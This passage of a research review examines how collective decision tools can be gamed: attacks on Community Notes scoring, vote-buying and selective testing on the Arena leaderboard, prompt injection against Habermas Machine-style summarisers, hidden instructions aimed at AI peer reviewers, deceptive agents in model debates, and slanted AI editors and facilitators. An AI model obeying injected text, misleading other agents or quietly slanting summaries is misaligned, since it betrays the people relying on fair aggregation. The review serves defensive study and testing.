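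The algorithm made many mistakes even without an attack. In a small test where everyone rated every note, it failed to publish 1.3% of the helpful ones. With realistic gaps in the data, it failed to publish roughly 30–40% of helpful notes under mild conditions, and over 80% when raters differed greatly in generosity.

The researchers then added "bad raters", who vote against helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this to every helpful note, without coordinating, the system published only unhelpful notes.

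The collapse is sudden because the filter meant to exclude bad raters fails once there are enough of them. The algorithm ignores raters whose verdicts match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. When bad raters are rare, they often disagree with the outcome, and the filter removes nearly all of them. When they make up about 12% of raters, they start to change the outcomes, so their votes match and the filter no longer removes them.

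Coordinated raters who attacked only notes with one political leaning could suppress every helpful note on that side when they made up about 20% of all raters. Notes on the other side were unaffected. The publication rate of the targeted notes fell from about 20% to about 1%, a drop that somebody monitoring the system could notice. The filter did harm here too, because most of the raters it removed were honest. When the honest raters were polarised, or mainly rated notes from one side, the share of bad raters needed fell to as little as 5%.

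Truong and colleagues studied what it takes to disable the system for a whole class of notes, while Selvam and colleagues studied what it takes to change one note, so their figures of 12% of raters and ten accounts are not directly comparable. About 1.15 million people had rated notes on X by June 2025, so 12% would be 138,000 people. Selvam and colleagues also ran their attack in reverse and found that a handful of ratings could push many displayed notes back below the threshold.

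The Tow Center, a journalism research institute, reported in Columbia Journalism Review that users on Telegram had organised to push displayed Community Notes back into the "Needs More Ratings" category.

### The safeguards that the simulations left out

Both studies attacked partial versions of Community Notes. Selvam and colleagues tested only the matrix factorisation. Truong and colleagues also included the filter for unreliable raters and a rule against notes with an extreme viewpoint, but they mention none of X's other protections in their account of the algorithm.

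One of those protections looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes in the same way and can discard their ratings. Another recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both mainly catch people who reuse accounts, so they make a long campaign harder but do little against a single attack. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale. This rule barely affects the attack that Selvam and colleagues describe, because its accounts already sit on both sides.

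Other rules can raise or lower the usual threshold of 0.40. X can require a score of 0.50 for a note that many raters have marked as, for example, badly sourced. A note already on display may stay up until its score falls below 0.39.

The simulations also stop when the attacker has finished voting. On the live site, a note that gains "Helpful" status gets more attention and more ratings, so a bad note may soon lose that status. Selvam and colleagues reasonably conclude that this makes attacks harder, but it may not make them hard enough if the attacker only needs the note to stay up for an afternoon.

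A more careful attacker might need fewer ratings than Selvam and colleagues found, because their study used an approximate search for the best ratings to add, gave every fake account average generosity, and ignored the post that each note was about. The bad raters in the other study have an unrealistic advantage because they know the true quality of every note. Real attackers would have to guess, although judging by the model that predicts scores from text, they could probably guess fairly well.

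These results show that the central formula is weak, but they don't measure how often attacks on X would succeed today. The weakness may matter more on other platforms, because a platform that copies the formula doesn't automatically get the safeguards around it. Meta, for example, first built its own notes system on X's open-source algorithm, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

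### Buying votes for an AI model

Public rankings of AI models raise similar problems. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site reveals the names only after the vote. Buyers and investors consult the ranking, so a high place is worth money to a model's developer.

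The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from pairwise contests and gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

1 / (1 + exp(−(Q_i − Q_j)/s))

where Q is a model's score and *s* sets the scale. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of contests.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that hiding the models' names doesn't prevent people from voting for a favourite, because they can identify a model from its answers. The simplest method, asking "Who are you?", exposed each of seven well-known models more than 90% of the time. The Arena already discards votes where a model gives its name, so the researchers also trained a simple classifier on the words that models use. With well-chosen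 questions, it recognised most of the 22 models they tested with over 95% accuracy.

They then added dishonest votes to a copy of the ranking, built from about 1.7 million real votes. Moving a model up one place within the top five took 322 to 1,236 added votes, and moving one from fifth to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom are easier to move because they have fewer votes. One climbed four places with 381 added votes.

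The attacker also has to wait for the target model to appear. Casting those 3,127 votes required about 206,000 questions, because most pairings didn't include the target. The researchers estimated that the attack would cost $440 if there were no defences, nearly all of it for training the classifier.

Defences work by making the attack more expensive, as they do for Community Notes. If each account could ask only 100 questions, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts. If the site ignored votes on questions that somebody had already asked, the attacker would have to train a new classifier for each question, at about $2.20 each, or roughly $453,000 for 206,000 questions.

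Unfortunately, this defence works worst against the companies that make the models, which have the most to gain, because a company can recognise its own model without a classifier by logging the model's answers or adding a hidden watermark to them.

Huang and colleagues also tried to detect dishonest voters by comparing each user's votes with those of ordinary users. This caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but not those who followed the published ranking. Their solution was to publish a slightly false ranking, so that anyone copying it could be identified. Adding more noise catches more attackers but makes the ranking less accurate for honest readers.

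The team told the Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot protection and rate limits, and was adding logins and further checks. Its operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, which is mildly reassuring, but an attacker who votes like everybody else would be hard to notice.

### Entering many times and publishing the best

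A company can also climb the ranking without fake votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena let some companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

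This helps because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

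How much a company can gain is disputed. The paper's summary box gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions, while its main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected in its published reply that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which it said the researchers chose arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this disappears as new votes come in.

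The two sides are largely measuring different things. Luck alone could plausibly add eleven points, and that gain would fade with new votes. But the versions a company tests usually differ in how well they suit the Arena's voters, and choosing one that suits them better produces a gain that lasts as new votes come in. The operators regard this as a success, since the site has helped the company find its best model. Singh and colleagues reply that the chosen version may be best only at pleasing Arena voters. More votes can't settle this dispute, because it is about whether those voters' preferences are a good measure of quality.

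The operators also pointed out that the identical models' margins of error overlap, so there is no evidence of a real difference between them. This is true, but it supports the critics, because if chance alone can separate two copies by four places, a company that may pick the luckier copy has an advantage. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that the operators' first response skipped this point. He added that the public could also have learned from the unpublished scores how well each company was doing.

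Companies can also use data from the contests to train their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores correlate 98.6% with the Arena's. But that correlation comes from models in ordinary use and might not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that companies can train for this kind of test, and weaker evidence of how many places they would gain on the leaderboard.

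Arena also accused the researchers of understating the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. This disagreement was mostly about definitions. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which makes competing models and had complained about how often the site showed its models. The Arena depends on AI companies to supply models. It said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. An open policy helps a company with 27 versions to test more than it helps a small laboratory with one.

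The critics wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Arena promised only to mark which models it had retired and, if a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, to label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. The label addresses scores that are high by luck, but the scores of unreleased versions stay hidden, and a company can still choose the version that Arena voters like best.

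By September 2025, LMArena (2025) had opened a public log of changes to its method, and its policy still limited the leaderboard to generally available models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) cites private testing and unequal exposure as reasons to distrust such rankings, but the paper relies on the 2025 findings and doesn't measure whether the newer rules have changed anything.

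### Whether open code and data help the attacker

The attack on Community Notes depended on material that X publishes. Selvam and colleagues used the code to work out where accounts and notes sit on the scale, and the ratings to train their model. The 48-hour delay hindered them only slightly. On the Arena, the public ranking lets a dishonest voter imitate an honest one.

Openness also made the repairs possible. A team from Stanford and X found the flaw using public data and tested it without experimenting on the live site, and X fixed it before the paper appeared. Truong and colleagues chose to study X because Meta and TikTok do not share their code or data with outsiders. If those systems have the same flaw, independent researchers have little chance of finding it, but attackers can still experiment on the live sites.

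Secrecy did the most harm in the case of private testing. Singh and colleagues had to reconstruct the practice from released votes and about 5,800 contests they collected from the site. Publishing the score of every version would have revealed the practice immediately while giving dishonest voters hardly any help.

Publishing code and delayed ratings therefore seems worth the risk when the operator will act on what outsiders find. X could change its scoring rule during a single research project. A city that bought its comment-sorting software from a supplier might be unable to change anything until the contract ended, and until then a published flaw would mostly help people who wanted to exploit it, such as the car park developer.

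## Red-team tests of language models that summarise, mediate and review

Community Notes and the Arena calculate scores from votes, so researchers could work out which votes would change the result. A language model that summarises comments has no short formula to analyse. An attack on it can be one paragraph of ordinary English, and the practical way to find out whether the attack works is to try it.

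### How a red-team exercise runs

The team starts with a threat model, such as the car park developer who can only fill in the comment form. It then chooses its own level of access. If it can read the model's instructions, it will find weaknesses faster, but it should repeat any successful attack through the comment form to see whether the developer could do the same.

The team should define success before it tries any attack. "The summary looks biased" is too vague, whereas anyone can check whether the summary names the car park as the most popular proposal. Language models can also give different outputs for the same input, so the team needs a baseline. If the model names the car park as most popular in 1 of 20 summaries of the untouched comments, and in 18 of 20 after the team adds a hostile comment, the attack clearly works. If the baseline had been 15 of 20, 18 would be only weak evidence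 that the attack had worked.

The team then runs its attacks and records all of them, including the failures. The supplier repairs what it can, and the team tests again. The second test needs new attacks as well as the old ones, because a supplier can block a particular sentence without fixing the weakness that the sentence exploits.

Who does the testing also matters. The supplier's own staff know the system best and can test every new version, but they may share the designers' blind spots, and their employer may not want to hear bad news. A contracted team brings an outside view, though the client usually decides what it may attack and whether anyone else sees the results. In a public exercise, the city would invite residents to attack a copy of the tool. Residents know local slang and disputes, but volunteers often repeat each other's ideas, and a successful attack may become public before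 the supplier has fixed the flaw.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It takes written opinions from a small group and produces a statement that the group can endorse.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI mediator works. One language model reads all the participants' opinions and drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32. A second model uses each participant's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each participant and combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs. Participants then rank the leading drafts themselves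 and write critiques of the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

*Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest advantage. The AI's advantage in speed was larger, as it needs seconds where a human mediator needs several minutes. Groups were also less divided after the process than before it. The paper cites later projects, including a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in which language models cut the time needed from months to hours. Participants' agreement with the resulting statements ranged from 84% to 96%.

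The simulated election probably gives some protection against prompt injection. Suppose a hostile opinion turns one of the 32 drafts into an advertisement for the car park. The second model predicts each person's ranking from that person's own opinion, so the hostile text can corrupt only one ranking. If the other four participants want a library, the advertisement loses. But the first model reads all the opinions together, so the hostile text could influence all 32 drafts. The election would then have no unaffected draft to choose, and only the participants' critiques could correct the statement.

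A participant can also cheat by exaggerating, without giving the model any instructions. Tessler and colleagues warn that this is a particular risk in systems that add up how strongly people feel, and they prefer rankings partly for that reason. Rankings limit the damage, but the Schulze method is still subject to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, so participants will sometimes get a result they prefer by giving an insincere opinion.

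### One hostile opinion in a small group

Gudiño and colleagues (February 2026 version) tested prompt injection on the opinions participants had written for the Habermas Machine. The data cover 1,034 people in the UK, in groups of about five. The researchers kept the 301 questions that begin with "Should" and drew 62 of them for the attack.

They took each set of opinions and replaced one opinion with a hostile text. There were 80 variants, which differed in three ways:

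- The text either told the model to drop its task or pretended that the task was finished and set a new one.
- It argued for the policy or against it.
- It used one of 20 wordings, four for each of five styles: emotional appeals, false authority, made-up statistics, direct orders, and claims that agreement is impossible.

Three small models, LLaMA 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B, then wrote group statements from both the original and the altered opinions. A classifier labelled every statement as for, against or ambiguous. The researchers measured success by the agreement rate, the share of pairs of statements in which the label stayed the same after the attack. They counted only the pairs in which the model had represented the group correctly before the attack.

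To see which groups were most vulnerable, they calculated each group's net position by averaging its members' opinions, counting an opinion in favour as 1, an unclear one as 0 and one against as −1. A group with one supporter, one member whose opinion is unclear and three opponents has a net position of (1 + 0 − 3)/5, or −0.4.

Agreement rates fell most sharply in evenly split groups, where net positions were near zero. Direct orders and claims that agreement is impossible worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, although the margins of error were wide. This suggests that the attacks worked less by persuasion than because the models failed to distinguish hostile text from legitimate instructions. Statements on education and the environment were easier to change than those on public spending. Attacks also succeeded more often when they pushed towards the positions of the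 Conservatives and Reform UK than towards those of left-wing parties that favour Scottish or Welsh independence or Irish unity.

In his doctoral thesis, Gudiño-Rosero, the first author, repeated the test on seven models, including the newer Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3. Texts that argued for a policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing ones into supportive ones. Texts that argued against a policy had less effect, turning 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of supportive ones into opposing ones. Ambiguous statements were the easiest to change in all seven models.

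Part of this weakness comes from the test's design, because each hostile text replaces a real opinion. If two people support a policy, two oppose it, and the attack overwrites one of the supporters, a perfect summariser that ignored the hostile text would correctly report that the remaining group leans against, with one supporter and two opponents. The test would count this as a successful attack. In a group that splits four to one, removing one person rarely changes the majority, so the problem mostly affects evenly split groups. Replacing an opinion with a blank would show how large this effect is. The effect can't explain all of the weakness, since the statements tended to move in the direction the attacker demanded.

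These tests did not examine the Habermas Machine itself, which used a 70-billion-parameter model trained for the task and held a simulated election. They asked a small general-purpose model to write one statement. All seven models in the thesis can run on a single graphics processor or are cheap to rent. A council might well buy something like them, but the results don't show how a leading model of 2026 would perform.

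### A defence that mostly teaches counting

Gudiño and colleagues' defence has three parts. A separate model, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, reads every opinion and replaces any that look like an attack with a note that the opinion was deleted. Another model then reduces each remaining opinion to a label (for, against or unclear) and a few bullet points, so that less of the attacker's wording gets through. Finally, the researchers retrained the model that writes the statement, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for working out the balance of opinion correctly. They trained it on the other 239 questions and kept half of their hostile wordings for the test.

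The detector flagged 99.31% of the hostile texts and none of the real opinions. Gudiño-Rosero gives the effect of each part on LLaMA 3.1 8B:

| Defence | Statements whose position changed under attack |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and simplified opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, simplified opinions and retraining | 20.2% |

The failures that remain in the second row are surprising. The detector removed more than 99% of the hostile texts, so those texts can't have caused most of the remaining failures. Most likely, the model is bad at working out what a group thinks, and losing one opinion is enough to change its answer. Retraining brought the largest improvement because it taught the model to count the people on each side before writing. A version that used a calculator instead of retraining reached 29.6%, which fits this explanation.

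A city could act on this without training a model. Ordinary software can count the labels, and the language model can then summarise the result, which it cannot change. An attacker could still affect the summary's wording or the label on their own comment, but not the total.

The defence also changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. If one consultation in a hundred were attacked, then over 100 consultations the defence would prevent about 0.4 distorted statements and change about 15 others. Some of those changes may be corrections, since the original model often counted badly. But the February 2026 paper found that the changes were concentrated in groups that leaned moderately against a proposal. At a net position of about −0.5, the defence changed between 55% and 80% of statements.

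### Views that go missing

Summaries tend to under-represent minority views even without an attack, as the test of 18 models on US opinions showed. Enríquez and colleagues point out that the text used to train language models often under-represents those views too. By contrast, Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave the minority too much weight. This is probably because the people who dislike a statement have the most to say in a critique. Someone who knew this could hold back their real argument until the critique round.

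Even a summary that includes every view can mislead. Gudiño-Rosero notes that a statement can present a minority's concerns as part of a single collective voice, so readers never learn that anyone disagreed.

The order in which a model reads the comments may also affect its summary. The original study used about 20 random orderings of each set of opinions, which keeps any one order from deciding the overall result but doesn't measure how much order matters. A red team can easily measure this by shuffling the same comments and comparing the summaries. If a comment has more influence when it comes last, the developer could exploit this by submitting one just before the deadline.

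### Delegates that nobody corrects

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that extends the Habermas Machine by letting AI agents take people's places in the discussion. At the time of the paper, it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions by itself, writes an opinion for the user, proposes group statements and ranks everyone else's. The platform picks the winning statement with the Schulze method and updates the result whenever somebody joins or changes their mind.

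The agents' opinions were more alike than they should have been. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each discussion on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Opinions were no less alike when agents had longer notes, or when the agents came from outside the platform and probably ran on a wider range of models. The interview figure comes from only 33 opinions, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Still, the most likely explanation is that a model fills the gaps in its notes with its own standard answer.

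This can create synthetic consensus without anybody intending it. It also makes real manipulation harder to detect. Event Horizon planned to find fake accounts by comparing what users had told their agents. Comparing what the agents write instead would be much less useful if honest agents write nearly the same thing.

Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to misrepresent them. But of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion from within the platform, only eight had ever revised one. Most of the other 83 probably never looked, though they may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote. An owner would therefore be unlikely to notice if an attacker altered their agent's notes.

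Low and colleagues studied ordinary use, not attacks, but the design is vulnerable because every agent can read all the opinions in a discussion before it writes and ranks statements. A hostile opinion could therefore corrupt every ranking, whereas in the Habermas Machine it can corrupt only one.

Measuring whether a group statement represents people is also difficult. The researchers compared ten ways of producing one and asked two language models to judge which statements fitted each user's views. One method beat the baseline in 87% of comparisons according to one judge and in 26% according to the other. If a red team relies on a single AI judge to decide whether its attack worked, the result may depend on which judge it chose.

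### A persuasive liar among debating models

Some systems have several models discuss a question before giving a final answer. Each model reads the others' answers and may revise its own. An attacker who controls one of the models doesn't need prompt injection, because that model can argue for the wrong answer.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues found in *When collaboration fails* (2026) that one such adversary lowered a group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding more models, more rounds of debate or simple warnings in the instructions didn't reliably help. Letting the models look things up could make the problem worse, because citations make bad arguments more convincing.

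*Persuasion from Within* (2026) trained one model to mislead the other models in a group, which cut the accuracy of the majority's answer from 69.1% to 25.6%. Three methods of filtering out suspicious messages left the honest models' accuracy at between 32% and 46%, because the adversary's messages were well written and looked normal. Training the honest models on examples of these attacks brought accuracy under attack back to 68.8%. They were trained against an earlier version of the same adversary, which may have made the test easier, but they also resisted a different attack almost as well. The adversary had little effect when it was at the end of a chain and could communicate with only one other model.

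Persuasiveness can cause problems even when every model is honest. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed photographs of plants. One, Grok, was among the least accurate and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, but it persuaded another model to change 324 times. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step are harder to persuade, and also become much more persuasive when other models can read their reasoning.

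The results also depend on details that a designer might think trivial. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* paired a team-leader model with an advisor that gave wrong answers. How often the leader rejected the bad advice depended on its instructions, the task, and the number, order and even names of the agents, so a red team that tests one arrangement learns little about the others.

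These experiments need a control, as the tests of group statements do. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) shows that models often change their answers when asked to think again, even if they haven't seen anyone else's. Attributing every changed answer to the adversary will therefore overestimate the adversary's influence.

The same paper raises doubts about the value of the debate. On 4,900 questions, the majority answer was right 77.35% of the time whether each model reconsidered alone or read the others' full reasoning, which took 57% more text. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites earlier work that also attributes most of the gains from debate to majority voting. If so, the simplest defence is to let each model answer alone and count the votes. An adversary in a group of five then controls one vote and cannot persuade the other four.

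This advice applies to questions with a right answer, like the exam questions in most of these studies. When residents discuss a bus depot, they may want to change each other's minds, and accuracy isn't the right measure. Whether a slanted AI can shift a group's views is a separate question that requires experiments on people.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

People are known to have tried prompt injection in peer review, which is a form of collective decision-making. In 2025, reports emerged that some authors had hidden instructions in their papers asking any AI reviewer for a favourable review, for instance by using text that human readers can't see. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) explains that authors control the document a reviewer uploads to a chatbot, though not what the reviewer types. Some commentators defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who were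 neglecting their job.

Experiments on whether hidden instructions in papers can sway AI reviewers seem to contradict each other. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, used 1,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and found that very simple hidden instructions could raise the acceptance rate to 100%. *Publish to Perish* (2025) took two rejected papers, added an instruction like those found in real papers, gave them to GPT-4o five times, and found no clear benefit.

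The baselines explain most of the difference. GPT-4o was already giving the two rejected papers very high ratings, so the hidden instruction had little room to raise them. Keuper found that many models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without any attack. For those models, a hidden instruction to accept could change the verdict on fewer than 5% of papers. Their larger fault is that they accept almost every paper, which removing hidden text wouldn't fix.

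Scores leave more room for manipulation than yes-or-no verdicts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites an experiment in which hidden text raised the review score from 5.34 to 7.99. In the author's own informal test, hidden instructions had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked the chatbot for criticism. Asking for criticism is an easy precaution and would also counter the models' general leniency.

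*ChatGPT* (2025) describes tests on 26 rejected ICLR papers and four commercial models, in which carefully written hidden text reliably changed the tone of a review, inserted particular markers into it or stopped the model from producing one. Editors could also hide a request for an unusual phrase in the copy they send to reviewers, and a review containing that phrase would probably have come from a chatbot. Reviewers who know about this check can remove the hidden text, so it would mainly catch careless reviewers.

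### When the red team fails to break in

Even a long run of failed attacks does not show that a system is secure. If a team makes 300 independent attempts of the same kind and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 failures about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who can try 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

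Even with the detector's score of 99.31%, if the developer puts a hostile text into each of the 141 fake comments and the detector misses 0.69% of such texts at random, the chance that at least one gets through is 62%.

Real attackers don't choose at random either. The 99.31% comes from thousands of hostile texts, but the researchers made them all by inserting different topics into 40 wordings of their own, none written to fool this detector. Gudiño-Rosero warns that any published detector becomes a target, because attackers can study it and design texts that get past it. The developer could download the same detector and rewrite a comment at home until it passed, however well the detector had scored in the test. The researchers also left out attacks that look like computer code, which models can read but people can't easily.

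A red team's failure to break a system doesn't prove the system is safe. A city can ask who tried to break it and how much time and access they had, and it can add a check that doesn't depend on predicting the attack. If councillors read 200 of the 5,000 comments, chosen at random, they should find about 19 that favour the car park and about 25 that favour the library. They would then have good reason to doubt a summary that called the car park the overwhelming favourite, even if nobody could explain why the model wrote it.

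## Experiments on whether a slanted AI changes what a group decides

The developer in the bus depot example has to invent residents or hide instructions in comments, but the company that runs the summariser only has to add a line to the model's instructions. If it added "begin with economic benefits", for example, every summary would lean a little towards the car park. A check for Sybil accounts would find nothing, because no account is fake. Each summary would also look reasonable by itself, since a fair writer might begin with economic benefits too. Someone would have to compare many summaries to see the slant, and the operator usually holds the records needed for that.

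### One line in the instructions

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) traced a slant on X to one such line. The "Explain this post" button on X gives users background on a post, written by the language model Grok. The company publishes the instructions Grok is given for this, so the researchers could run them on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each. Every answer contained three claims, and they used another language model to classify each claim by the side it supported.

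Grok's claims supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice posts, by an estimated 24 percentage points. When the post was pro-life, most claims supported it and 4% opposed it, compared with 35% and 10% when it was pro-choice. The researchers then removed each of the four guidelines in turn. The slant was no longer statistically significant without the one that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives".

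That guideline doesn't mention abortion, and nothing in the test suggests that its writers had it in mind. But an operator who wanted this result could get it with a sentence that looks just as innocent.

### A writing assistant that leans

The same team studied tools that polish people's posts, like one that LinkedIn offered for over two years. They took posts on topics such as feminism, atheism and climate change, up to 200 from each side of each topic, and asked language models to improve them while keeping the author's meaning. Five classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The slant is the score after editing minus the score before, so a post that goes from 0.60 to 0.66 has a slant of +0.06. The researchers left out edits that switched sides, because the writer would probably notice them.

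Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, pushed posts towards "in favour" on all of these topics except atheism, and the other models had broadly similar slants. A model's slant was only moderately correlated (0.41) with the opinion it gave when asked directly, so asking a model for its opinion is a poor test of how it will edit. On atheism, for example, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction.

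To estimate what this could do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula for how opinions spread. At each step,

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in neighbours' posts

where λ is a person's stubbornness. The change is that people now see their neighbours' posts after the AI has edited them. In the simplest version, an edited post expresses

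*m* × opinion + (1 − *m*) × ν

where ν is the position towards which the AI pulls everyone. If people are equally stubborn and influence one another evenly, the average opinion in the end moves by the average slant of a single round of edits, multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

Suppose the average opinion is 0.48, just below the middle, the AI pulls towards 0.80, and *m* is 0.9. One round of edits adds 0.032 to the average. With λ at 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9, so the average settles near 0.54, which probably changes the majority view. With λ at 0.1, the multiplier is 4.7 and the average reaches 0.63.

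The researchers also simulated the effect of Gemma's measured edits on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users. When 60% of users had the assistant, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off slant. This is a ratio, so the shift can still be small if the slant is tiny. The ratio also depends heavily on how stubborn users are. In the simple version of the model, it cannot exceed 2.3 when stubbornness (λ) is 0.3.

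The posts, the AI's edits and the links between users are real, but the researchers made up the users' starting opinions and stubbornness, and the formula determined how they reacted. This part of the study therefore doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) also uses language models in place of the people, and describes its results as hypotheses that still need to be tested on humans.

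### What happens to the person writing

Experiments with people supply part of what the simulation lacks. A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech gave participants a deliberately biased autocomplete tool. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, attitudes moved towards the AI's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

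The simulation leaves out this effect. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an edit influences the post's readers but not its writer, so the simulation may underestimate the AI's influence in this respect.

Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent their attitudes from shifting, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. A more pointed warning worked in a different setting, described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, where 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less persuasive to those who had first read that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. But ChatGPT was arguing truthfully for the consensus among economists, so the warning helped preserve people's misconceptions. Someone who wanted to discredit an honest facilitator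 could use the same method.

### Three people, three charities and a facilitator

Group decisions are harder to study because each group counts as only one observation. Parisi, Thain and colleagues ran two such experiments at Google DeepMind, with 879 participants in groups of three (*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, 2026). Three times, with different charities each time, each group divided money among three charities, talked for five minutes by text and then gave final figures. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the results, and groups that agreed more closely had more say over the money.

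The first experiment compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, compared groups without a facilitator to groups facilitated by one of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarised the discussion, and the other intervened when it detected a problem, such as a silent member or members agreeing without giving reasons. Both had instructions to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

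Neither version of the facilitator made a significant difference to consensus. On a 100-point scale, agreement rose by 28.9 points during discussions without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the other version. There was little room for improvement, since at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

But the allocations differed. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less from groups with the problem-spotting facilitator and 3.8 points less from groups with the summariser. Judging from the transcripts, this may be because facilitators often repeated the splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, which made a figure that one person had typed in passing look like a serious option.

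The researchers hadn't planned this analysis. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons, and about one should look significant at the 5% level by chance. The reported p-values were below 0.1%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the result needs repeating. The sums were also small. If every group had counted equally, the two facilitators together would have cost the charity about $65 of the second experiment's $6,281.

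Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But they rated how well the group had heard them at 4.4 out of 5 with a facilitator and 4.5 without, and the number of messages per person was no more equal with a facilitator. Their complaints were mostly about interruptions and long messages. Nobody inside a single group could have noticed the 5.5-point shift, because it appears only in averages across groups.

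*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event, with the relevant facts divided among the members. A GPT-4o facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed which city the groups chose. The two results are compatible because a group that must pick one city will usually pick the same one after a small change in its members' views, whereas even a small change shows up in how a group splits money.

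An assistant's settings can also affect who talks to whom. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people discussed controversial topics in groups of three or four and could change groups every few minutes. Some configurations of AI message suggestions reduced their tendency to group with people who agreed with them. An operator could use such settings to influence a decision without changing any of the arguments.

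None of these facilitators had instructions to favour an outcome. One that did might shift more money, or it might annoy people into resisting.

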